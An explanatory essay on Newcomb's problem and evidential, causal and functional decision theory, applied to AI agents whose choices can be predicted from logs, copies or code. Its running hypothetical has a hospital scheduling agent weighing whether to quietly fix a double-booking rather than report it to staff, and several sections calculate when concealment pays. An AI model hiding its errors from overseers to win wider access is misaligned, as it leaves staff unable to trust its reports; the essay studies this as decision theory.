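# Evidential and causal reasoning by AI agents that people or other systems can predict

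## Newcomb's problem and the two ways of reasoning about a predictor

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what each option will lead to. Its main versions usually imply the same choice, but they imply different choices when someone has already predicted what the agent will do and acted on the prediction, because the agent's choice is then evidence about an outcome it can no longer cause. Philosophers have discussed such cases since 1969, nearly always with a human chooser and an imaginary predictor. With AI agents, the predictor can be real. An AI agent is a program that takes actions towards a goal, and the people who run it can copy it, test it and read records of its past actions. Anyone with that access can predict its next choice and act on the prediction before the agent chooses.

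The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Gardner's March 1974 Scientific American column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's own shorter restatement. A being that is very good at predicting people's choices has set out two boxes. Box 1 holds $1,000, and box 2 holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take both boxes or only box 2. The being put the million in box 2 if it predicted that the chooser would take only that box. It left box 2 empty if it predicted that the chooser would take both boxes or leave the decision to some random event. The chooser knows all of this, and the being finished setting out the boxes before the choice began.

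Later versions of the problem differ slightly from Nozick's. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) makes the first box transparent and the second opaque, as most versions now do. Nozick gave no figure for the being's skill at predicting and spoke only of the chooser's "enormous confidence" in it, whereas the predictor in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) has been right 99% of the time. Taking only the opaque box is now called one-boxing, and taking both is called two-boxing. The payoffs are as follows.

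| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### The argument for each choice

One-boxers argue from how the choice usually turns out. Nearly everyone who takes only the opaque box leaves with $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000, because the predictor foresaw their choice. The chooser has no reason to think she is an exception, so one-boxers conclude that she should take only the opaque box.

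The argument for two-boxing starts from the fact that the million is already in the opaque box or it isn't. If it is there, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both pays $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing leaves the chooser $1,000 better off either way, so decision theorists say it "dominates" one-boxing. Nozick imagined that the opaque box is transparent on its far side and that somebody has been staring into it for a week. That onlooker knows whether the million is there, and in either case sees that a one-boxer gives up $1,000.

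Dominance reasoning is not always sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who doesn't study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He forgets that studying changes his chance of passing. Many of the readers who wrote to Scientific American thought that two-boxers make the same mistake, because the probability that the million is in the box differs with the choice. Nozick had considered and rejected this reply in his first paper. He argued that the same reasoning would imply that a man who would be happier as a scholar should become a baseball player, merely because a taste for scholarship comes with a gene for a fatal disease, even though his career cannot alter his genes. For Nozick, dominance reasoning fails only where the act influences the state of the world, as studying influences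 an exam result, and taking a box does not influence a prediction that has already been made.

Nozick concluded that one should take both boxes. He granted that this answer is less clear in Newcomb's problem than in his parallel cases, and he asked people who would take only one box to say what the difference is. Yudkowsky (2010) quotes the passage at length in *Timeless Decision Theory*.

Two-boxers expect to find the opaque box empty, so they are not trying to outwit the predictor. They think taking both boxes is still right, because if the opaque box is empty, taking it alone would pay nothing. When one-boxers point to their winnings, causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this answer, arguing that the predictor rewards the choice regardless of the reasoning behind it.

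Of the first 148 letters to Scientific American, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 two-boxing, and the rest proposed cheating or rejected the set-up. Professional philosophers lean towards two-boxing. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) cites a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. One-boxers and two-boxers agree on how much money each kind of chooser will probably get, so stronger evidence of the predictor's accuracy would not settle their disagreement.

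### The two formulas

Each argument corresponds to a way of computing an act's expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by a probability. The theories differ over which probability to use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act on whose performance it would expect the best outcome. It ranks acts by

EDT value of a = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

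where a is the act, o runs over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the value of an outcome, and P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given that the agent performs the act. A conditional probability measures evidence and is silent about causes. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads on the next toss becomes more probable, though the first toss does nothing to the second. Put informally, EDT advises the act that the agent would be gladdest to learn it had performed.

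Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act that it expects to cause the best outcome. It ranks acts by

CDT value of a = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

where P(o | do(a)) is the probability of the outcome if someone reached into the situation and set the act to a, leaving everything that came before as it was. Everitt and colleagues show exactly where the formulas separate. They add a hidden state s, which in Newcomb's problem is the content of the opaque box, and expand both probabilities over it:

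P(o | a) = Σ P(o | s, a) × P(s | a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | s, a) × P(s)

EDT and CDT differ only in the last factor. An agent using EDT revises its belief about the box in light of the act it is considering, while an agent using CDT keeps the belief it already had.

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1981) gives another formulation of CDT, which weights each possible outcome of an act by the probability that it would occur if the agent performed that act. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box would hold the same amount whichever act the chooser performed, so this version also favours two-boxing.

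EDT cannot assign a value to an act that the agent is certain it will not perform. P(o | a) equals the probability of o and a together divided by the probability of a, so it is undefined when the probability of a is zero. This seldom matters for people but may matter for programs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses agents that know their own source code and could in principle work out their next action from it. One remedy it describes is to have the agent occasionally act at random, so that it never becomes certain of what it will do. Everitt and colleagues require that the agent's model of the world give every act a nonzero probability.

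### The numbers

Let R be the predictor's accuracy: the probability that the prediction is right, given the choice that the agent actually makes. Suppose first that R is the same for both choices, and measure value in dollars. EDT then values one-boxing at

R × 1,000,000

and two-boxing at

(1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

One-boxing has the higher value whenever R is above 0.5005.

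| Accuracy R | EDT value of one-boxing | EDT value of two-boxing | CDT advantage of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $1,000 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Many of Gardner's correspondents did this calculation and got the same cutoff. Nozick noted that the cutoff holds only for someone who values each additional dollar as much as the last.

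The cutoff depends on the ratio of the two prizes. EDT recommends one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy, R, exceeds 1/2 + S/(2L), where S is the small sure prize and L is the large uncertain one. If L is $1 million, the predictor would have to be right more than 55% of the time when the visible box holds $100,000, and more than 75% of the time when it holds $500,000. With the prizes in the original story, EDT would recommend one-boxing even if the predictor were wrong four times in ten. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a predictor need not be much better than chance when the stakes are high enough. Their examples are spouses who predict their partners' faithfulness and employers who predict whether a new hire is trustworthy.

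A predictor can have a good overall record and still give EDT no reason to recommend one-boxing. Suppose the predictor is right about one-boxers with probability R₁ and about two-boxers with probability R₂. EDT then recommends one-boxing if R₁ + R₂ > 1.001. A predictor that always guesses "one-boxing" has R₁ = 1 and R₂ = 0. If nearly all the agents it meets are one-boxers, it will nearly always be right. But it fills the box for everyone, so an agent's choice is no evidence about what the box contains, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. This is why the definition of R refers to the choice actually made.

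CDT uses the probability q that the agent assigns, before choosing, to the box being full. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever q is, and the calculation does not use R. Some theorists think that a perfectly reliable predictor makes one-boxing plainly rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on CDT's behalf that even then the one-boxer would have done better by taking both boxes.

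CDT's recommendation changes if the predictor has not yet examined the agent. If the agent can commit to one-boxing beforehand, the commitment causes the predictor to fill the box, and as Yudkowsky notes, every decision theory supports making it. Timing also matters when other people can rewrite the agent's program. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its copy. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A programmer who can still rewrite the agent after the copy is made should make it defect, because the change does not affect the copy.

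### Theories that evaluate policies

Policy-based decision theories evaluate an agent's whole policy, or the procedure that produces its decisions, instead of a single act. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it may meet. The best-known example is Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT). An agent that follows FDT treats its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would yield the best outcome. The predictor has a model of the same function. When the agent supposes that the function returns "one box", it also supposes that the predictor foresaw this and filled the box, so it one-boxes. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes one-boxing as the *ex ante* optimal policy, meaning the best one to have chosen in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they lack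 a satisfactory account of how to reason about a function returning something that it does not return, and other philosophers dispute FDT on further grounds.

### Why AI agents make the problem practical

When the chooser in Newcomb's problem is human, the predictor is the hard part to believe, because nobody can put the same person through the same choice twice with the memory of the first time erased. This is possible with an AI agent. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) notes that one can run several copies of an agent, erase its memory, inspect its source code, and use that code to observe it in simulated environments. Developers also test models before release, and operators keep logs of what their agents did. A business that expects to deal with somebody's AI agent may be able to buy access to the same underlying model and try out an offer on it beforehand.

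Copying also puts things that resemble the agent into its surroundings. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers produced by training, and many instances of a model can run at once on the same weights. Newcomb-like problems are decisions in which a choice is evidence about an outcome beyond what it causes. *Embedded Agency* traces them to some other part of the environment behaving as the agent does, whether that part is a very similar agent, a good model of the agent or a simulation of it. An AI agent may share a marketplace with thousands of such counterparts, whereas few people ever meet one.

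The predictor can still be wrong. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so one instance may take one box where another takes two. Test conditions also rarely match those of actual use, and developers replace old versions of a model with new ones. People therefore have to estimate R for a real AI agent, separately for each choice if possible. A Newcomb-like problem also requires someone to act on the prediction. A log that no one consults doesn't create such a problem, however accurately it could have been used to predict the agent. Neither does a partner who waits to see what the agent does and then pays accordingly, because the choice causes the payment, and EDT and CDT agree.

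### Three sources of prediction

A predictor can base its prediction on records of similar agents, on a run of a copy of the agent, or on an inspection of the agent's workings. R could be the same in all three cases, but the link between the choice and the prediction would differ, and what the choice can cause might differ too.

Predicting from records takes the least effort. The predictor looks up how other instances of the model chose in comparable situations and forecasts that this one will do the same, without examining it. The agent's choice is then evidence of how similar agents behave, and therefore of what the predictor found in the records, because the same training shaped both this choice and the recorded ones. The agent's choice cannot change the records. These forecasts miss whatever distinguishes this agent from the others, unless someone has sorted the records by that difference.

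Running a copy of the agent can reveal much of what the records miss. The predictor gives the copy the same description of the boxes, notes its choice and fills the opaque box accordingly. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) treats the human version of this as a situation with two choosers, the real person and the one in the predictor's simulation, who are tied together and share their interests. The agent's choice is strong evidence of what the copy chose, because the same code with the same input gives the same output, apart from random sampling. It is harder to settle what the choice can cause, because an instance that cannot tell whether it is the real agent or the copy (a question of self-locating belief) has to allow that its own output may determine what goes in the box. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) examines prediction by simulation and leaves open whether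 the correct decision is the same for an AI as for a human.

The predictor in Nozick's own illustration uses inspection. It is a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains before making a forecast. A person can inspect software by reading its code. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a researcher with a reputation for honesty and for predicting AI systems in simple thought experiments, who gets hold of an agent's source code. If the code is short and contains an explicit rule for choosing boxes, the researcher can predict the choice from that rule, even for a situation in which nobody has ever run the program. The neural network behind a present-day AI agent contains no such explicit rule. An inspector would have to infer the choice from the network's weights or internal activity, which is much harder than running a copy. When inspection succeeds,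 the agent's choice is evidence of the features the inspector found, but it can't have caused them because it happens later.

An agent may know how accurate a predictor is without knowing how it makes its predictions. Nozick's chooser has heard that the being predicted many other people's choices correctly. That is a reason to believe that R is high, and it is equally good whether the being worked from old files or measured brains. For CDT, not knowing the method can matter more than the value of R, because the method determines whether the agent's output could have affected what is in the box. It could not have done so if the prediction came from a log. But if the predictor ran a copy of the agent, the agent may be that copy, and its output may then determine whether the box is filled.

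## Prediction from the records of similar agents

In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI agent to plan its operating theatres. The agent can only suggest changes to the timetable, and the managers are deciding whether to let it make changes itself. They read the logs of several hundred earlier runs of the same model instead of testing the agent. They pick out the runs in which the model booked two operations into one room and count how often it told the staff. If it usually did, they will let the agent make changes from Monday. On Friday evening, when the managers have decided but not yet announced anything, one instance of the model notices that it has just made this error. It can report the error or quietly correct it.

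Suppose that this instance will run until the end of next week, that nobody will read its log before then, and that its only goal is to fit in as many patients as it can during its own run. Reporting costs it one patient, because someone has to stop and check the timetable. Wider access would let it fit in 200 more. Reporting then corresponds to taking only the opaque box, and correcting the error quietly corresponds to taking both. Whatever the managers decided, the instance fits in one more patient by keeping quiet. (An agent that also valued honesty might report the error for that reason alone, and EDT and CDT would agree.)

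The instance's choice is evidence of what the logs contain, but it cannot change them. If the instance reports the error, it has some reason to think that earlier instances usually did too, and that the managers have widened its access. By the cutoff formula given earlier, EDT recommends reporting if the managers' forecast is right more than 50.25% of the time. CDT recommends keeping quiet however accurate the forecast is.

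### Whether anyone faces such a problem

Some philosophers have doubted that people ever face a Newcomb problem in real life. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, wrote in 2014 that it involves a "science-fictional situation" that no real person will ever face. In a chapter of *Newcomb's Problem*, a 2018 collection edited by Ahmed, José Luis Bermúdez examined the real-life cases that others had proposed and argued that none was genuine. He challenged his opponents to describe one fully and to explain how a rational person could come to hold the probabilities it requires. The blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, however, suggests that Calvinists who believe in predestination do face such a problem, and that an experimenter could stage one if the subject was reasonably confident that the set-up was as described.

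The statistician Radford Neal takes up Bermúdez's challenge in *When to take one box, when to take two*, published in August 2026. His participants are people, and his predictor uses ordinary survey statistics. It sorts people into categories by facts such as where they were born, whether they have taken a philosophy course, their height and their brain size. Groups of people differ on average in almost everything, so they presumably differ in how often they take one box.

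In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% would take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% would. A predictor that expects each person to do what most of her category does correctly predicts 73% of the one-boxers and 89% of the two-boxers. To be equally accurate about both groups, it has to randomise. If it always predicts one-boxing for the smaller category and predicts it 13.9% of the time for the larger, it correctly predicts 77% of each group. That is far above the 50.05% accuracy at which EDT starts to recommend one-boxing.

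To collect the statistics, the predictor would have to deceive people by staging fake Newcomb problems and inventing a record of success, because people's answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do with real money. An operator of AI agents doesn't need to deceive anyone if the model has already faced the situation in ordinary use and the logs show what it did.

### When the chooser knows too much

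Neal lists thirteen conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem. Most of them spell out the familiar story. The chooser must have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, for instance, and must not be trying to influence how anyone predicts her in a later round. The most demanding condition concerns what she knows about herself. If B stands for everything she knows, then

P(prediction correct | one-box, B) = P(prediction correct | two-box, B) = R.

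She must have no reason to think that the predictor is better or worse at predicting her than at predicting other people.

Neal illustrates the condition with a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger. The contestant is a philosophy graduate student, and the predictor has asked her only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes. She can therefore work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, and she learns nothing more about it from her choice.

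The problem survives if participants don't know which category they belong to, because the condition then holds exactly, even if they know how the predictor treats every category. If they know their own category but have little idea how its members choose, the condition often holds approximately. In one calculation, the predictor's overall accuracy is 0.7, and the two categories cover 60% and 40% of the population. A participant in the larger category should put the accuracy of the prediction about her at 0.727, and a participant in the smaller one should put it at 0.660. Neal thinks private knowledge is the biggest threat, since someone who thinks of a seemingly unusual argument for taking both boxes may doubt that a predictor who relied on categories could have foreseen it.

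An AI agent could easily know so much already that its own choice would give it little further evidence. If the scheduling agent can open the hospital's log store, it can count the reports and infer what the managers decided. It might learn nearly as much from published test results for the model. Neal works out how quickly the evidence weakens in a related case, a prisoner's dilemma between two strangers from the same population. Suppose a player has already seen n such choices, split evenly between cooperation and defection. Her own choice should then move her estimate that the stranger will cooperate by about 1/(2n + 2), up if she cooperates and down if she defects. With stakes like those in Newcomb's problem, EDT stops recommending cooperation once she has seen about 1,000 cases. If the hospital had relied on a single earlier run picked at random, the scheduling agent would reach that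 point after seeing about 200 cases.

So the example partly meets Bermúdez's challenge. It explains why the managers can predict the agent and why the agent's choice is evidence of what is in the logs. But that evidence is useful only to an instance that hasn't already learned how the others behave.

### One prediction for everyone

The managers make a single decision that covers every instance of the model, so their case resembles a simpler problem that Neal calls impersonal, in which the predictor doesn't examine individuals. It estimates q, the proportion of the population that would take one box. If q is above one half, it puts the million in everyone's opaque box, and otherwise it leaves every opaque box empty. Participants know that q is either R or 1 − R, where R is some number above one half, but they don't know which.

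Suppose a participant starts out thinking that the two values are equally likely and regards herself as typical, so that her own chance of taking one box is q. If she takes one box, Bayes' rule gives

P(box full | one-box) = (0.5 × R) / (0.5 × R + 0.5 × (1 − R)) = R.

By the same calculation, if she takes both boxes, the opaque box is empty with probability R. Her choice therefore matches the majority's with probability R, although nobody has forecast her choice in particular.

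Counting people gives the same answer. Let R be 0.8, and imagine two towns of 100 people each. In one town, 80 people take one box, and the boxes are full. In the other, 20 people take one box, and the boxes are empty. Of the 100 one-boxers, 80 live in the town with full boxes, so a one-boxer who doesn't know which town she lives in should be 80% confident that her box is full.

Participants don't know whether this predictor has filled the boxes, unlike with the predictor that always guesses "one-boxing". Their choices are evidence about whether it has, so EDT recommends one-boxing. CDT still recommends two-boxing. The two towns would be paid as follows.

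| Share of one-boxers in the town | Opaque boxes | Each one-boxer gets | Each two-boxer gets | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,200 |
| 20% | Empty | $0 | $1,000 | $800 |

In each town, two-boxers receive $1,000 more than their one-boxing neighbours. But the town of mostly one-boxers is more than a thousand times richer. If we pool the towns, one-boxers receive $800,000 on average and two-boxers $201,000, because most one-boxers live in the rich town. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Both comparisons are correct, and the dispute is about which one should guide a person who doesn't know which town she lives in.

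Neal compares people within the same town. Either everyone in a town gets the million or no one does, so a one-boxer just gives up $1,000. He says that two-boxers expect to be poor and one-boxers expect to be rich, yet the two-boxers are always richer. An evidentialist can accept all of this, but she doesn't know which town she is in, and she considers her choice part of her evidence about that.

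### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Causal theorists usually support their view with a medical case, which has the same structure as Nozick's example of the scholar and the gene. Susan would enjoy smoking. She believes that smoking doesn't cause cancer, and that the two are correlated only because a lesion tends to cause both. Nearly everyone agrees that she should smoke, since abstaining would not remove the lesion. But smoking is evidence that she has the lesion, so EDT seems to imply that she should abstain.

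Evidentialists usually answer with the "tickle defence". The lesion presumably makes people smoke by making them want to, and Susan can feel whether she wants to. If she does, that desire, the "tickle", is already evidence that she has the lesion. Once she takes it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT also recommends smoking. Neal suspects that people reach the answer by causal intuition and find the defence afterwards. He accepts that the defence works whenever the common cause acts through beliefs and desires that the chooser is aware of.

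He therefore changes the case so that the lesion affects how people decide. Everyone wants to smoke, and everyone knows that smoking is correlated with cancer but that a randomized trial of smoking found no difference in cancer rates. The remaining explanation is that the lesion inclines people towards a decision rule that recommends smoking, such as CDT. No tickle comes before the choice, so EDT now recommends abstaining. Neal thinks Susan should still smoke, because her reasoning can't change whether she has the lesion.

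Ahmed has called this kind of case absurd. He argued that a realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation, and their decision rule could not explain that. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that a common cause cannot change which rule a rational agent follows. Neal replies to Ahmed by stipulating that everybody knows about the correlation. He replies to Eells that careful people have disagreed about decision theory for decades, so at least some of them must be following a mistaken rule. He admits that his story is implausible, though not much more so than the usual one.

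A common cause that acts through the decision rule is much less far-fetched for AI agents. Training can shape how every instance of a model reasons as well as what it pursues, so the common cause behind the hospital's logs may well act this way. If it does, the tickle defence helps only partly. Suppose the instance writes out its reasoning before it acts, and notices halfway through that it is leaning towards reporting the error. It has then already learned something about the logs. But Ahmed points out that if two players in a prisoner's dilemma share a chancy process of deliberation, neither can learn everything she could from it about the other until she has finished deliberating. The same applies to the instance and the logs.

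EDT can also have implications that few people would accept when the evidence comes from a common cause. Neal describes a conscientious voter who supports the liberal candidate. Conscientious people mostly support the conservative, and they tend to decide whether to vote in similar ways. Her voting is therefore evidence that many of them will vote too, which would hurt her candidate. Under EDT, she should stay at home even if voting takes almost no effort. Under CDT, she also has little reason to vote in a large election, but only because her vote is so unlikely to decide it.

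### Why aren't you rich?

Evidentialists reply, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" This is the one-boxers' original argument, which appeals to how the choice usually turns out. The dialogue *Newcomb University* makes fun of the causal theorist on these grounds. The university's electrical outlets scan people's brains and set their own programs in advance. Whichever program is set, touching the outlet turns out better than leaving it alone. A character called Causey touches one and gets a shock, while his guest walks past unharmed. He tells her that she has missed a wonderful melody, but admits that nobody has ever heard it.

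David Lewis, who favoured two-boxing, considered this argument a standoff. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) quotes Lewis's remark that one-boxers are "richly pre-rewarded". Lewis meant that two-boxers may go on thinking that this proves nothing, and one-boxers that it proves something.

The argument from riches is weaker when the prediction comes from records. A smoker with cancer can say that her lesion was not her fault, and a two-boxer in the poor town can say much the same about her neighbours. The argument compares populations, and no one chooses her population by choosing boxes. Neal finds the argument more troubling when the predictor simulates the chooser's thoughts, because he thinks one-boxing can then be right even by CDT's standards.

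Causal theorists also argue from what the chooser would do if she knew more. The philosopher John Pollock imagined that the predictor relies on a gene and that the chooser can take a test for it. She would take both boxes whatever the result, so Pollock concluded that she should also take both without the test. Ahmed answered that these are different decisions, because her choice is evidence of what is in the box before the test but not afterwards. Insisting that only the causal facts matter in both cases would assume what Pollock needed to prove.

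Ahmed's answer is consistent, but in the hospital case it has the odd result that an instance following EDT would refuse free information. Suppose the managers are right 80% of the time, and the instance initially thinks it equally likely that they did or didn't widen its access. Under EDT, reporting the error is worth 0.8 × 200 = 160 patients. Now suppose the instance can look at the logs for free before it chooses, which none of the earlier instances could do. If it looks, it will keep quiet whatever it finds, because its choice will no longer be evidence of whether the managers widened its access. Looking is therefore worth only 0.5 × 200 + 1 = 101 patients, assuming that the decision to look is not itself evidence, so the instance would refuse. An instance following CDT would be indifferent to looking, because it would keep quiet either way.

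Price proposes a compromise, siding with evidentialists when the prediction is "supernatural" and with causalists in more realistic cases, where he thinks evidentialists should also accept the causal answer. A manager reading logs is an ordinary predictor, so on this view the instance should presumably keep quiet. The comparison within a population supports the same answer, though it doesn't prove EDT inconsistent. It shows that, whatever is in the logs, no instance fits in more patients by reporting than by keeping quiet.

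### One instance and the developer

The developer who trains the model faces a different problem, like that of someone who can decide how a whole town will choose. Suppose that, before any of the logged runs, she has to choose between a model that reports its errors and one that corrects them quietly. If she chooses the reporting model, the logs will be full of reports, the managers will widen its access, and each later instance in this position will fit in 200 more patients. If she chooses the quiet model, the managers will refuse to widen its access, and each such instance will fit in one more patient. Her choice causes what goes into the logs, so EDT and CDT both recommend the reporting model.

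The developer can't get the same result by training the model to reason causally. Each instance would then correct its errors without reporting them, for reasons that are sound by its own standards, and this would appear in the logs. Causal decision theory therefore gives her a reason to build an agent that doesn't apply the theory when deciding whether to report its errors. She could also give the agent an independent reason to report them by training it to care whether the staff know about its mistakes.

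The developer's advantage lasts only until the managers have read the logs and decided. If she then changes the model for the following week only, she is in the same position as the single instance, because her change can no longer affect Monday's access. It will still appear in the logs that the managers read at their next review.

Policy-based theories recommend that the instance choose as the developer would, provided that the logged runs carried out the same decision procedure. If the earlier runs used the same weights in nearly the same situation, an instance that follows FDT reports, because if the procedure returned "report", the logs would be different too. If the logs come from an older model that merely tended to behave alike, FDT gives much less reason to depart from CDT. In a comment on Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021), Vladimir Nesov proposed thinking of the agent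 as the algorithm that acts through its instances, instead of as one instance that controls the others. One of his reasons is that an agent's policy can also determine which instances exist. For example, a hospital might stop using a model because of its logs.

In practice, the instance's choice would probably also have causal effects, because its log joins the records and the managers may read them again before their next decision. Neal excludes such effects from a genuine Newcomb problem by requiring that only the present round matter to the chooser. If later rounds matter too, the instance is in much the same position as a voter. One more report among several hundred is unlikely to change the managers' minds, so an instance that cares only about its own patients still has almost no causal reason to report. Neal cites an argument by Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan that voting can still be worthwhile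 for people who care about others, because the chance of deciding the result falls as the electorate grows, but the number of people who benefit rises in proportion. An agent that cared about the patients in every later run could reason the same way, and CDT might then recommend that it report the error.

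## Prediction by running a copy of the agent

The hospital's managers could also predict what the agent will do by running a copy of it on another machine. On Friday afternoon, they show the copy the timetable with the double booking and see whether it reports the error. If it does, they widen the agent's access from Monday. The copy must receive exactly the input that the original will receive on Friday evening, including the clock time, and its messages must not reach the staff.

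An instance that notices the error cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy. Both run the same code on the same input, so they reason in the same way. Any argument that convinced the original that it was the original would also convince the copy, and the copy would be wrong. Each can only assign a probability to being the copy. This is a self-locating belief, because the instance may know everything about the set-up except which instance it is.

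When the managers relied on logs, nothing the instance did could affect their decision. If they instead run a copy, and the instance is that copy, its report causes them to widen the agent's access. CDT may therefore recommend reporting the error, or one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, without assuming that a choice can change the past. Scott Aaronson, who considers himself a one-boxer, writes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that this is the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him.

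### How likely the agent must be to be the copy

Let s be the probability that the agent assigns to being the copy, and suppose that the copy cares about the money the original will receive. If the agent is the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the original's box. If it is the original, taking one box gives up $1,000. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing when

s × 1,000,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000,

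which is when s is above about 0.001. For a small sure prize S and a large uncertain prize L, the threshold is S/(S + L). If the visible box held $100,000, s would have to be above 1/11, or about 9%.

If there is one copy and one original, and the agent cannot tell which it is, the natural value of s is one half. One-boxing is then worth $499,500 more than two-boxing. Two-boxing no longer dominates, because it is better only if the agent is the original.

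EDT recommends one-boxing too. In *When to take one box, when to take two*, Neal calculates that one-boxing's advantage under EDT is $999,000 × R, about twice its advantage under CDT if the predictor is accurate. CDT counts only what one instance's choice causes, while EDT also counts the matching choice that the other instance will probably make.

The threshold is so low that CDT can recommend one-boxing even to an agent that doubts the predictor runs copies. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the predictor consulted records, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it ran one copy. Then s is at least 0.005, so CDT recommends one-boxing. Copies whose answers nobody uses make no difference, however many there are. If a developer runs the agent a thousand times with imaginary boxes, no money depends on those runs, so the agent can ignore them when it compares its options.

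### A copy that cares only about itself

The argument fails if the copy cares only about what happens to itself. The predictor will probably delete the copy soon after it answers, whatever it chooses, so the copy has no reason to prefer either choice. The agent should then choose as if it were certainly the original, so CDT recommends two-boxing unless s is exactly 1. EDT still recommends one-boxing, because the original's choice is evidence of what the copy chose.

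The scheduling agent has this kind of goal, since it counts only the patients in its own run, and the copy's run includes no real patients. Under CDT, it would not report the error. If its goal were the number of patients the hospital treats next week, the copy would share that goal, and CDT would recommend reporting the error whenever s was above 1/201. The developer's wording of the goal could determine whether the agent reports the error.

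Neal thinks it would be bizarre for a simulated person not to care about the real one, since their thoughts are nearly identical and neither can be sure which she is. He also argues that people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about her exact present self would have no reason to care about her own future. These arguments may persuade people, who do care about their futures, but they have less force for software. A developer can write a goal that carries over to a copy unchanged, such as "increase the balance of this account", or one that doesn't because it refers to "this run".

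### Near-perfect prediction and AI participants

Neal argues that a predictor could be right about people nearly every time, say 99.99%, only by simulating their thoughts. A statistical predictor can sort people by more and more attributes, but a description that includes the details of someone's brain will match nobody in the records. A choice can also depend on small accidents, such as whether a certain memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks during a calculation. Aaronson calls the prediction problem "you-complete" because a person could base her choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters. A reliable predictor would therefore need a model detailed enough to count as another copy of her.

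Neal uses this to argue against EDT. Many people find one-boxing attractive because they imagine a predictor that is almost never wrong. If such a predictor must run simulations, CDT also recommends one-boxing, so the intuition doesn't favour either theory. Someone could object that this isn't a Newcomb problem, because the chooser in a Newcomb problem must know that the boxes are already filled. Neal would then say that a Newcomb problem with near-perfect prediction is impossible.

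His argument is less convincing for AI agents, because some are much more regular than people. If one model takes one box in 9,999 runs out of 10,000 and another takes both boxes just as consistently, a predictor that knows which model it is facing can predict almost perfectly from records of past runs alone. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that an AI agent might be a copy.

A predictor can copy an AI agent exactly, whereas quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a brain. Neal notes that if the AI's surroundings are also artificial, the predictor can run a duplicate on a faster computer and learn the choice in advance with certainty. He leaves open what the AI should choose, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would create two conscious beings or one. He raises the same question about a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware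 errors.

The threshold calculation requires only that the agent assign a probability to being the copy and that both runs share a goal. It assumes nothing about consciousness. If two identical runs counted as a single agent, it would make no sense to ask which one the agent was. The agent's choice would determine both whether the box was filled and which boxes were taken, so one-boxing would be better by $999,000.

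### Several unreliable copies

Because of random sampling, one copy of a language model may not choose as the original will. A careful predictor could run several copies and go with the majority. Neal analyses the case of three copies when every instance deliberately randomises, taking one box with probability p. The probability that at least two of the copies take one box is

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

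and the original can expect $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p). This is highest when p is about 0.99983, and it then comes to $1,000,000.08. The gain over always taking one box is only eight cents, but it shows that the best policy can involve some randomness.

An instance can work out the same probability while it is choosing. It is the original with probability 1/4 and one of the copies with probability 3/4. If it is a copy, its choice affects the prediction only when the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of one-boxing is therefore

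(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − (1/4) × $1,000,

which is zero when p is about 0.99983. If the instances one-boxed more often than that, the other two copies would disagree so rarely that an instance would do better to take both boxes. EDT and CDT agree about this case, because Neal assumes that an instance learns about the others from the probability it settles on and not from how its own randomisation turns out.

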